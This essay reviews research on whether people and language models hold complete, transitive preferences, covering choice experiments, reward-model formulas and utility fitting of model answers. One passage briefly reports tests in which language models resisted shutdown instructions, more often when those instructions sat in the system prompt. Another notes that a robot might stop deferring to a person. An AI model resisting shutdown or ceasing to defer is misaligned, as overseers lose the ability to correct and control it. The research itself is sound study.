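In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober dispute that standard. They imagine an academic who meets a student three times a week and always picks the meeting place nearest to where she has just taught.

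| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | alumni centre | library | coffee shop |
| Wednesday | library | coffee shop | alumni centre |
| Friday | coffee shop | alumni centre | library |

Over the weeks, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, although her ordering is transitive every day.

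Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether a mixture of transitive orderings could have produced a person's choices. Write P(x, y) for the share of the time that the person chooses x over y. Whenever an ordering puts x above y and y above z, it also puts x above z, so any mixture must satisfy

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

The academic passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Another colleague chooses the alumni centre over the library 90 per cent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 per cent of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop only 70 per cent of the time. This colleague fails, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is more than 1. Tversky's test would not have detected this failure, because the colleague's majority choices contain no cycle.

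Six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one of these inequalities, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. In 107 sets of pooled answers from other research, Regenwetter and colleagues found four significant violations, about as many as chance alone would give. They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student made 818 choices, covering two sets of cash gambles and one set with prizes such as film rentals and coffees. Only one student violated the inequalities significantly, and did so in both cash sets but not with the other prizes. The test was sensitive enough to catch 77 per cent of 1,000 simulated people whose choices no mixture could produce.

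Some researchers are not convinced that the cycles have disappeared. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor review six replications of Tversky's task and fit a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time. The model fits most individuals well, and many of them show the majority cycles it predicts. A mixture of orderings can also produce majority cycles, as the example of the academic shows, but it gives no reason to expect one direction over another.

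The mixture model keeps transitivity by dropping the assumption of one stable ordering, which the standard model needs. For the academic this matters little, because the day explains the change and a modeler can include it in the description of the options. Nobody has identified a similar condition that explains why a student takes gamble b over gamble c on one trial and c over b on a later one.

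### Looking for gaps

Tversky's participants had to choose one gamble from each pair, so they had no way to express a preferential gap. Researchers who look for gaps must offer a third answer and then show that the people who give it are not indifferent.

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (2015), Cettolin and Riedl used two urns of 100 balls each and a prize of 15 euros for drawing a ball of the chosen colour. The first urn had a known ratio of red to black balls, which changed by five balls from one question to the next, from all red to all black. The second had an unknown ratio. In each of the 21 questions, participants could pick an urn or let a fair random device choose.

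The design is a version of the small-improvement test. Someone who is indifferent between the urns when the first holds 40 winning balls should prefer the first urn when it holds 45. Someone who hands over the choice only when indifferent should therefore do so at most once. Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 participants who had made plainly bad choices at the ends of the scale. Of the 35 they analysed, 48 per cent handed over the choice at least twice, most of them in consecutive questions.

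People do not seem to hand over choices just because the options are close in value. When the researchers replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment of 7.50 euros, 90 per cent of participants handed over the choice at most once, although everyone still faced questions in which the two options were nearly equal in value. In a third experiment, the researchers raised the prize from the unknown urn to 20 euros. The questions that people handed over shifted towards higher chances of winning from the known urn, as expected if people had only a rough range for the unknown odds.

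Some people may like to let chance decide even when they can rank the options. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), adds an experiment to separate this taste from incomplete preferences. Among the participants with the puzzling pattern, about half behaved as if they had incomplete preferences, about a third as if they liked randomising, and the rest as if both applied. The original result therefore overstated how many people have incomplete preferences.

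Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, avoid the coin toss by asking people directly. Their 639 online participants compared pairs of gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. They could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. An algorithm used the answers to estimate each person's preferences and then chose a gamble for that person from a new pair. It ignored "I don't know" answers, so people had a reason to give that answer when they couldn't rank a pair.

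Thirty-nine per cent reported a gap at least once, but gaps made up only about 3 per cent of all answers. Nielsen and Rigotti gave another 200 people questions with some payoffs hidden, to see whether they used the last two answers differently. In the table, the first amount is the payoff if the word is not a verb, and x and y are the hidden amounts.

| Comparison | One ranked higher | Exactly the same | Don't know |
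|---|---|---|---|
| (14, x) and (14, x) | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| (14, x) and (8, x) | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| (14, x) and (14, y) | 13% | 51% | 36% |
| two gambles with payoffs given as long formulas | 46% | 6% | 48% |

People evidently distinguish a tie from a gap. In the main experiment, they also reported ties between gambles with similar payoffs and gaps between gambles that were further apart. Gaps were nearly as common when the researchers stated the odds (37 per cent of people reported at least one), so most gaps seem to come from uncertainty about how much risk to take rather than about the word of the day.

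Nielsen and Rigotti suspect that people have many more gaps than they report. The same participants also went through all the pairs with only the first two answers available. In 14 per cent of the cases where they ranked one gamble higher with four answers available, they chose the other with only two. If every such reversal is a sign of a gap, 98 per cent of participants had at least one.

This figure is weak evidence, because ordinary carelessness could produce it. If people gave the wrong answer 7.5 per cent of the time, independently in each round, about 14 per cent of their answers would reverse, and over some fifty questions nearly everyone would have a reversal. That error rate is plausible, because even when one gamble paid more whatever the word turned out to be, participants failed to rank it higher in 11 per cent of cases.

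A better argument is that people reversed their choices most often on the questions that other people most often answered "I don't know" (a correlation of about 0.8). Uniform carelessness would not produce this pattern, but mistakes that become more common as comparisons get harder would. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that their data can't distinguish gaps in preferences from choices that vary at random.

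Experiments can also let people avoid a choice by postponing it. Nielsen and Rigotti describe an experiment with headsets in which 35 per cent of participants paid a small fee to decide later. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, but someone who expects to learn more by waiting does, even if they can already rank the options. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports that most participants who deferred departed from the standard model more by hesitating than by contradicting themselves. Transitive but incomplete preferences explained most of these people's behaviour better than a complete ordering did.

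Estimates of how many people are indecisive vary a great deal with the method. Nielsen and Rigotti cite an early experiment in which about 10 per cent of people displayed indecision, and a later one in which 87 per cent marked themselves as unsure about at least one choice on a list. It is fairly safe to say that many people have some gaps in their preferences, but nobody has a good estimate of how many gaps a typical person has.

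Gaps and ties in people's preferences account for only a modest part of the apparent cycles. People who must choose without a preference may well choose inconsistently, and Nielsen and Rigotti did find more violations of transitivity when they forced people to choose (4.0 per cent of choices against 1.7 per cent). But only 29 per cent of the violations under forced choice involved a pair that the person called tied or unranked when those answers were available, compared with 22 per cent of the consistent choices. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) likewise finds departures from both completeness and transitivity in the same data, and points out that most theories give up one condition while keeping the other.

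### Adding a decoy

Suppose an airline's website shows the flight F and the train T, and then adds F-minus, which nobody should want because F is cheaper. F-minus may still make F look like a bargain and draw customers away from the train. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported this decoy effect in 1982, in experiments on choices between products.

Variation in people's orderings can't explain this effect. Any ordering that puts F first among the three options also puts F above T when only those two are available. So adding F-minus can't raise the share of the time that someone chooses F, however their ordering changes from day to day. A preferential gap between F and T does allow the effect. Both options are then maximal with or without the decoy, so the agent's preferences don't determine which one it chooses, and the decoy could.

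The decoy effect may not matter much outside the laboratory. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin argued in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) that the effect depends on describing every feature of a product by a number. It disappeared when people tasted a drink, or saw a photograph of a hotel room instead of a quality score. This suggests that the effect comes more from how people compare figures in a table than from a general feature of their preferences. It still counts against the standard model for the many purchases that people make from tables of figures, such as booking a trip.

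### Choosing and pricing

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often rank two options differently depending on how they are asked, which is also inconsistent with a single ordering. They offered people a bet with a high chance of a moderate prize and another with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked what each was worth to them. Far fewer chose the riskier bet and put a higher price on the safer one.

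Similar reversals occur in choices that involve no risk. Cailloux and Destercke describe a study of two plans for a polluted beach, a full clean-up for 750,000 dollars a year and a partial one for 250,000. Of 104 people who chose between them, 48 per cent chose the full clean-up. Another 170 people named the cost at which the two plans would be equally good, and only 12 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up. People seem to give more weight to the most prominent criterion, here pollution, when they choose than when they name a figure.

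Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for one, rather than reporting one they already had. Cailloux and Destercke draw a related conclusion, that preferences are incomplete. They count an attraction as a preference only if it survives irrelevant changes in how the options are presented, so they treat two options as unranked if a person's ranking of them changes with the question. This definition is reasonable, but it implies that anyone whose answers depend on the question has incomplete preferences, even someone who feels sure each time.

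*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that such results need not mean that preferences change. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the safer bet. They choose it 80 per cent of the time, but price it higher only 55 per cent of the time because naming prices is harder. If the errors are independent, 36 per cent of people will choose the safer bet and price the riskier one higher (0.8 × 0.45), while 11 per cent will do the opposite (0.2 × 0.55). Errors alone can therefore produce the lopsided pattern that Lichtenstein and Slovic found.

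If a person has a stable preference and errors don't favour either side, both methods should point to the preferred bet more than half the time, but not necessarily equally often. If members of a group have different preferences, even more combinations of the two rates are possible. O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out the possible combinations under several sets of assumptions and compared them with 323 earlier experiments. Under the strictest assumptions, 45 per cent of the experiments fell outside the permitted range, but only 20 per cent did so by a statistically significant margin.

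Even under the strictest assumptions, the permitted range covers half of all possible results, so the test will miss many real changes in preference and cannot settle the matter in favour of noise. O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore turned to 424 experiments in which the same people had both chosen and named values. These paired answers allow a far more powerful test, which rejected stable preferences in about 80 per cent of 84 groups of data.

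The differences didn't follow the familiar pattern, though. In about half of the groups, people seemed more cautious when choosing than when naming values, and in the other half they seemed less cautious. The direction depended on the options. Choosing made people more cautious when they compared a sure amount to a two-outcome gamble, and less cautious when the gamble had three outcomes. The result also assumes that preferences and errors are normally distributed and independent of each other, and the differences could come from that assumption being wrong. Still, it is the best evidence so far that the method of asking changes more than the amount of noise in people's answers.

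### Telling error from structure

Percentages alone are often not enough to tell whether someone's ordering changes or whether they have a fixed cyclic preference and sometimes make mistakes. The academic's ordering changed from day to day, so she chose each meeting place over the next one in the cycle two thirds of the time. Someone with a fixed cyclic preference who made a mistake on every third choice would produce the same percentages.

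The academic and the person with the cyclic preference would differ if asked about all three pairs on the same day. Apart from slips, the academic would never give a cyclic set of answers, while the other person would give one about a third of the time (8/27 with no mistakes and 1/27 with three). Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, questions the reanalysis of Tversky's data on related grounds, since the reanalysis assumes that people draw a new ordering for every choice. If an ordering instead lasts for a while, whole sets of answers contain evidence that is lost in the percentages. A high error rate should also count against an explanation. Regenwetter and colleagues object to theories that need people to err nearly half the time, and cite a study whose results could be explained without cycles only by assuming error rates above 25 per cent.

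The useful data for studying gaps in preferences are repeated choices before and after a small improvement to one option. In the simplest theory of error, every option has a place on one scale, and people make fewer mistakes when the options are further apart. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains that this theory implies strong stochastic transitivity. If someone chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, they must choose x over z at least as often as the higher of those two rates.

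The booking example shows how demanding this requirement is. Suppose a traveller picks the train over the 80-euro flight 52 per cent of the time and, when offered the same flight at 80 or 90 euros, picks the cheaper one 99 per cent of the time. The theory requires her to pick the train over the 90-euro flight at least 99 per cent of the time. She would more plausibly pick it 55 or 60 per cent of the time, because the extra 10 euros is easy to see but doesn't make a train easier to compare with a flight.

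Such a result would refute the theory of errors on a single scale, but not every theory of error. A defender of complete orderings could still say that the traveller has one and makes more mistakes when options differ in many ways. To test this, an experimenter would have to raise the fare step by step, repeat each choice many times, and let her answer that she doesn't know. If she often gave that answer over a wide range of fares, and the range stayed the same when she had more time and better information, calling her choices mistakes would explain very little.

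## Whether language models have a preference ordering

Someone studying whether a traveller can rank two trips can let her answer that she doesn't know. Companies that train language models also ask people to compare options, but usually don't let them give that answer.

In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many of these picks to give each answer a score. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The scores put all possible answers to a prompt in a complete ordering, even if the people who made the comparisons have no complete ordering themselves.

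### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) is the score of answer A, the probability that a person picks A over B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot how to get to a meeting, and the answers recommending the flight, the train and the bus score 2, 1 and 0. The formula gives the flight answer a 73 per cent chance of beating the train answer, since 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73, and an 88 per cent chance of beating the bus answer. These predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same results.

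To find the scores, the training program minimises the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With the scores above, each choice of the flight answer over the train answer adds 0.31 to the total, and each choice of the train answer over the flight answer adds 1.31.

A single score can't reproduce a cycle. Suppose people pick the flight over the train, the train over the bus and the bus over the flight, each two thirds of the time. A two-thirds chance requires a score difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three differences would therefore have to add up to about 2.08, but differences taken round a loop always cancel to zero. The best compromise gives all three answers the same score and so predicts an even split for every pair. (A mixture of complete orderings can also produce these percentages, as it did for the academic choosing meeting places.)

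A single score also can't distinguish a gap, where people can't compare two answers, from a tie, where they are indifferent. If people split evenly between the flight answer and the train answer, the two get equal scores in either case. Suppose 88 per cent of people then pick a discounted flight over the original one. The discounted flight must score 2 points more, so the formula predicts that 88 per cent will also pick it over the train. But if people couldn't compare the original flight with the train, they may still split almost evenly between the discounted flight and the train, as the traveller might at either fare, and then no set of scores fits all three comparisons.

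Benavoli and colleagues prove a related result about a person choosing between options she can't compare. In their model, she has two utility functions and combines them with a weight that varies from one choice to the next. In the booking example, suppose the traveller's value for a kilogram of CO2 varies around 0.6 euro, with a standard deviation of 0.08. She picks the flight F over the train T whenever the value falls below 0.5625, which happens about 32 per cent of the time. But she always picks F over F-minus, because F is cheaper whatever value she puts on CO2.

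A learner that assumes one utility function would infer that she slightly prefers the train and makes a mistake about a third of the time, though she has made no mistakes. Her inconsistency grows with the size of the trade-off between the two utility functions and disappears when neither option involves a trade-off, unlike the inconsistency of someone who can't tell similar options apart. The Bradley–Terry formula can't represent this difference, because it assumes the same amount of noise for every pair.

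Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the current way of aligning AI systems is "flawed from the start". Their proof doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because a reward model that learns the traveller's average weight may still recommend trips she is happy with. The more serious danger arises in the assistance game, where a robot may take her inconsistency for error and stop deferring to her. This problem disappears for a rational person if she can say that she can't choose and the robot learns several utility functions. In a simulated example, Benavoli and colleagues recovered two utility functions from 100 choices in which the chooser could keep both options. Estimating several functions is harder than estimating one, so they expect such a robot to be more uncertain and to defer more often.

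### Reward models that allow cycles

Some newer reward models score pairs of answers. The general preference model gives each answer a vector v and computes

s(A, B) = v(A)ᵀ W v(B),

where the matrix W guarantees that s(B, A) = −s(A, B). The probability of picking A over B is then σ(s(A, B)). In the simplest case, each vector is an arrow of length 1 on a flat surface, and s(A, B) is the sine of the angle from A to B. If the arrows for the flight, the train and the bus point in directions 120 degrees apart, each answer beats the next with probability σ(0.87), or about 70 per cent.

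*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested this model on cyclic preferences constructed from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset, and found that the model captured these preferences better than Bradley–Terry scores did. Because the researchers built the data to contain cycles, the result shows that the model can learn cycles, but not how common cycles are in ordinary feedback.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in the vector model. Suppose the traveller can also get a lift that is better in every way than the flight, the train and the bus. In two dimensions, no arrow for the lift can beat all three, because their arrows would have to lie within the same half-circle, and arrows that form a cycle never do. Adding dimensions solves this case, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, some longer cycle has no possible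 answer that beats every member.

Their solution is to add an ordinary score to the vector part:

s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + v(A)ᵀ W v(B).

If the lift scores 2 points more than each of the other three answers, and the vector part can change a comparison by at most 1 point, the lift beats each of them at least 73 per cent of the time, but those three can still form a cycle among themselves.

An ordinary reward model scores answers relative to a prompt, so it can rank the flight above the train for a weekday trip and below it for a weekend trip. In Huang and colleagues' model, the prompt also determines how much the vector part counts, so the answers to one question could come close to a plain ordering while the answers to another form a cycle.

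When preferences form a cycle, every answer loses to some other answer, so there is no best answer to train the language model towards. Huang and colleagues train it towards a Nash equilibrium, which here means a mix of answers that no other mix beats more than half the time. For the flight, the train and the bus, this means giving each answer a third of the time. Training starts with the ordinary scores and gradually brings in the cyclic part.

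On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, they report a small improvement of 1.23 per cent with the Gemma-2B-it model, which did particularly well on questions with tied answers. Language models trained with the full method reached win rates of 44.75 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0 (adjusted for the length of answers) and 46.8 per cent on Arena-Hard. These rates were well above those of models trained with an earlier method on either older kind of reward model. But this comparison changes the training method as well as the reward model, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from allowing cycles.

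With enough dimensions, a pairwise model can also fit the case where a large majority choose the discounted flight over the original flight, but people still split evenly between the discounted flight and the train. It can therefore reproduce the choices that a gap leads to, if someone has collected comparisons with improved options.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

Training a language model on scores from an ordering doesn't guarantee that its own choices follow one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by asking 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and averaged over both orders of the options.

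They then fitted a model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which the utility of each outcome varies around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, the language model should choose the first 84 per cent of the time. There are 124,750 pairs of outcomes, so the researchers asked about only some of them, concentrating on outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few previous comparisons. They tested the fit on answers they had held back.

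The fit improved with the size of the language model, and cycles became rarer. The largest models produced a cycle in less than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in 25 per cent of them, so this is strong evidence of order in the answers. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, even when they had to work out the probabilities themselves.

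Mazeika and colleagues also report that preferences become more complete as models grow. They measure how confidently a model picks one option and how consistent it is when the question changes slightly, but neither tests completeness. An agent that is indifferent between all options has complete preferences but no confidence in any choice, and an agent with preferential gaps can't show them if it has to answer "A" or "B".

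Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied the same method to GPT-5.1 with 144 teaching scenarios, asking about all 10,296 pairs ten times each. The answers were transitive in 99.78 per cent of the triples he sampled, and the fitted utilities predicted the preferred scenario in 92.79 per cent of comparisons. Many comparisons were probably easy, because a third of the scenarios followed an educational principle and another third contradicted one. But the model also had consistent preferences on questions that divided a panel of 23 experts. For instance, it favoured emotional responsiveness, while only 5.9 per cent of the experts who answered a follow-up question preferred an AI that gave emotional support directly to one that referred students to people.

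### Wording, order and free choices

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes to the question altered the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and placed the question after long passages about software. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly, which suggests that the broad ranking is stable. But the outcomes included both a gift of 10 dollars and a global catastrophe, and correlations over such a wide range can stay high even if many pairs of outcomes with similar utilities switch order.

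The order of the options mattered more. On pairs where GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often chose whichever option was labelled "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. In support, they show that utilities fit the answers much better after averaging over both orders, so that always answering "A" counts as choosing each option half the time. But a model that couldn't compare the options might also choose by position, and averaging would then make it look indifferent.

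Where an instruction appears can also affect what a model does. Benavoli and colleagues describe tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models were told to let a shutdown interrupt their tasks. Most models resisted shutdown more often when this instruction was in the system prompt, which is meant to take precedence, than when it was in the user's message. An ordering of outcomes alone doesn't explain this difference, because the outcomes were the same.

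Mazeika and colleagues compared the fitted utilities with models' answers to open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities predict more than answers of "A" or "B", though the models often named a different option.

A model's stated values may also conflict with its choices. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to GPT-4o's utilities for saving different numbers of lives in different countries, and calculated that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They note that the same model may deny valuing one country's people more than another's if asked directly. This conflict doesn't establish that the exchange rate is its real value and the denial a pretence, because both come from answers to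 questions, and the rate also depends on the fitted curve. People's choices between options and the prices they put on them can likewise imply different rankings, and neither method is always the better guide.

### Improving an outcome step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that an agent with coherent values should respond predictably when an outcome gets better. They took outcomes from the collection that Mazeika and colleagues used and had the language model Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing one property at a time. Human reviewers revised some of these seven-step ladders, and another model, GPT-5.5, then checked whether each step was a real improvement, which left 100 ladders.

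The researchers compared every step with 30 fixed statements and asked each question 20 times, reversing the options in half of the trials. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gave a curve of seven win rates, which passed if the win rate never fell from one step to the next. The main measure was the share of each model's 3,000 curves that passed. The table shows the models tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

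| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Larger models did not consistently do better. The middle model in the GPT-5.4 family did better than the largest, both with and without reasoning, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed 60.0 per cent of the time without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the output of larger ones may make the small models more coherent, but they didn't test this. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a great deal. It made little difference to Nemotron and Opus, and GLM did worse with it.

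Misunderstanding the ladders can't explain most of the failures, because the models chose the better of two steps on the same ladder 97.3 per cent of the time on average. Yet a model might prefer the flight with a fee to the train, the train to the flight without the fee, and the flight without the fee to the flight with it. If it makes all three choices reliably, its strict preferences form a cycle.

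This is consistent with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found. Three outcomes drawn at random from a varied list will rarely include two versions of the same thing, so their test mostly misses cycles of this kind. The ladder test is also strict, since a single fall anywhere on a curve counts as a failure. If falls occurred independently at each of the six steps, a rate of about one in twelve per step would produce GPT-5.4's score of 58.6 per cent. The 16 configurations averaged 0.932 on a measure of how closely a rising curve fits the win rates, where 1 is perfect.

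A further test confirmed that the models responded to the improvements. Ajayi and colleagues used the position on the ladder to predict answers they had held back. They measured the chance that a case where the model chose the ladder outcome would have a higher predicted score than one where it didn't. It averaged 91.8 per cent, compared with 66.4 per cent when they shuffled the steps.

A less obvious flaw in the pass rate is that flat curves also pass. A model that always answered "A" would produce a win rate of exactly half at every step and get a perfect score. Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the study, but its average curves are almost flat. Only 58.0 per cent of its comparisons with reasoning, and 63.5 per cent without, showed a significant upward trend, the two lowest figures for any configuration. Some flat curves are sensible, since no improvement to a kayak makes it as important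 as preventing a disaster. Others could reflect a preferential gap that the improvements were too small to close, so a high pass rate doesn't show that a model has a complete ordering.

Failing the test doesn't always show incoherence either. An agent that had a preferential gap and chose at random would produce some falls even though its preferences contained no contradiction. This probably explains only some of the failures, because Ajayi and colleagues report that the models usually chose the same option nearly every time. The researchers also acknowledge that some neighbouring steps may have been too similar for the models to tell apart.

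Without reasoning, models had an average pass rate of 38 per cent on personal freedom, 40 per cent on religion and 68 per cent on life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the rates differ because models reproduce the moral disagreements in their training data. This is plausible, but the final set had only three ladders about personal freedom, one about religion and four about life and species, so the differences may come from the particular outcomes in those ladders.

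### What a good fit establishes

Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility function to the answers of large models and found a regular ranking that carried over to pairs they hadn't used for the fit. Ajayi and colleagues cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs for the view that one can always fit a utility function to a set of choices. This is too dismissive of the evidence, because if the outcomes are fixed, no utility function can fit a cycle, and one fitted to random answers would not predict new ones.

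The accuracy figure is less informative about the strength of each preference. A prediction counts as correct if it identifies the option that the model chose more often, so a predicted probability of 51 per cent for that option is correct even if the model chose it every time. The fit also does not show how the model would rank slightly altered outcomes, which accounted for most of the failures in the ladder study.

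Mazeika and colleagues found that they could predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity using a simple linear formula, and that the predictions were better for larger models. This shows that the model contains information about how it ranks outcomes, but not that it uses this information to choose.

They also retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on new questions. The share of open questions on which the model named its highest-utility option fell only from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent. This suggests that the retraining affected free choices as well as forced ones, although this small model's free choices were only weakly linked to its forced ones even before retraining.

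A version of the small-improvement test could help to separate indifference from gaps. Researchers could take the pairs on which a model always picks the option labelled "A" and slightly improve one of the two outcomes. An indifferent model should then choose the improved outcome in either position. If the model still chose "A" in both orders, even though it preferred the improved outcome to the original in a direct comparison, indifference would no longer explain its answers. Either a gap or a habit of choosing "A" in hard comparisons would explain them. It would help to distinguish these two explanations if researchers let the model reply that it can't compare the outcomes, and checked whether it gives that reply for the same pairs when the wording changes.
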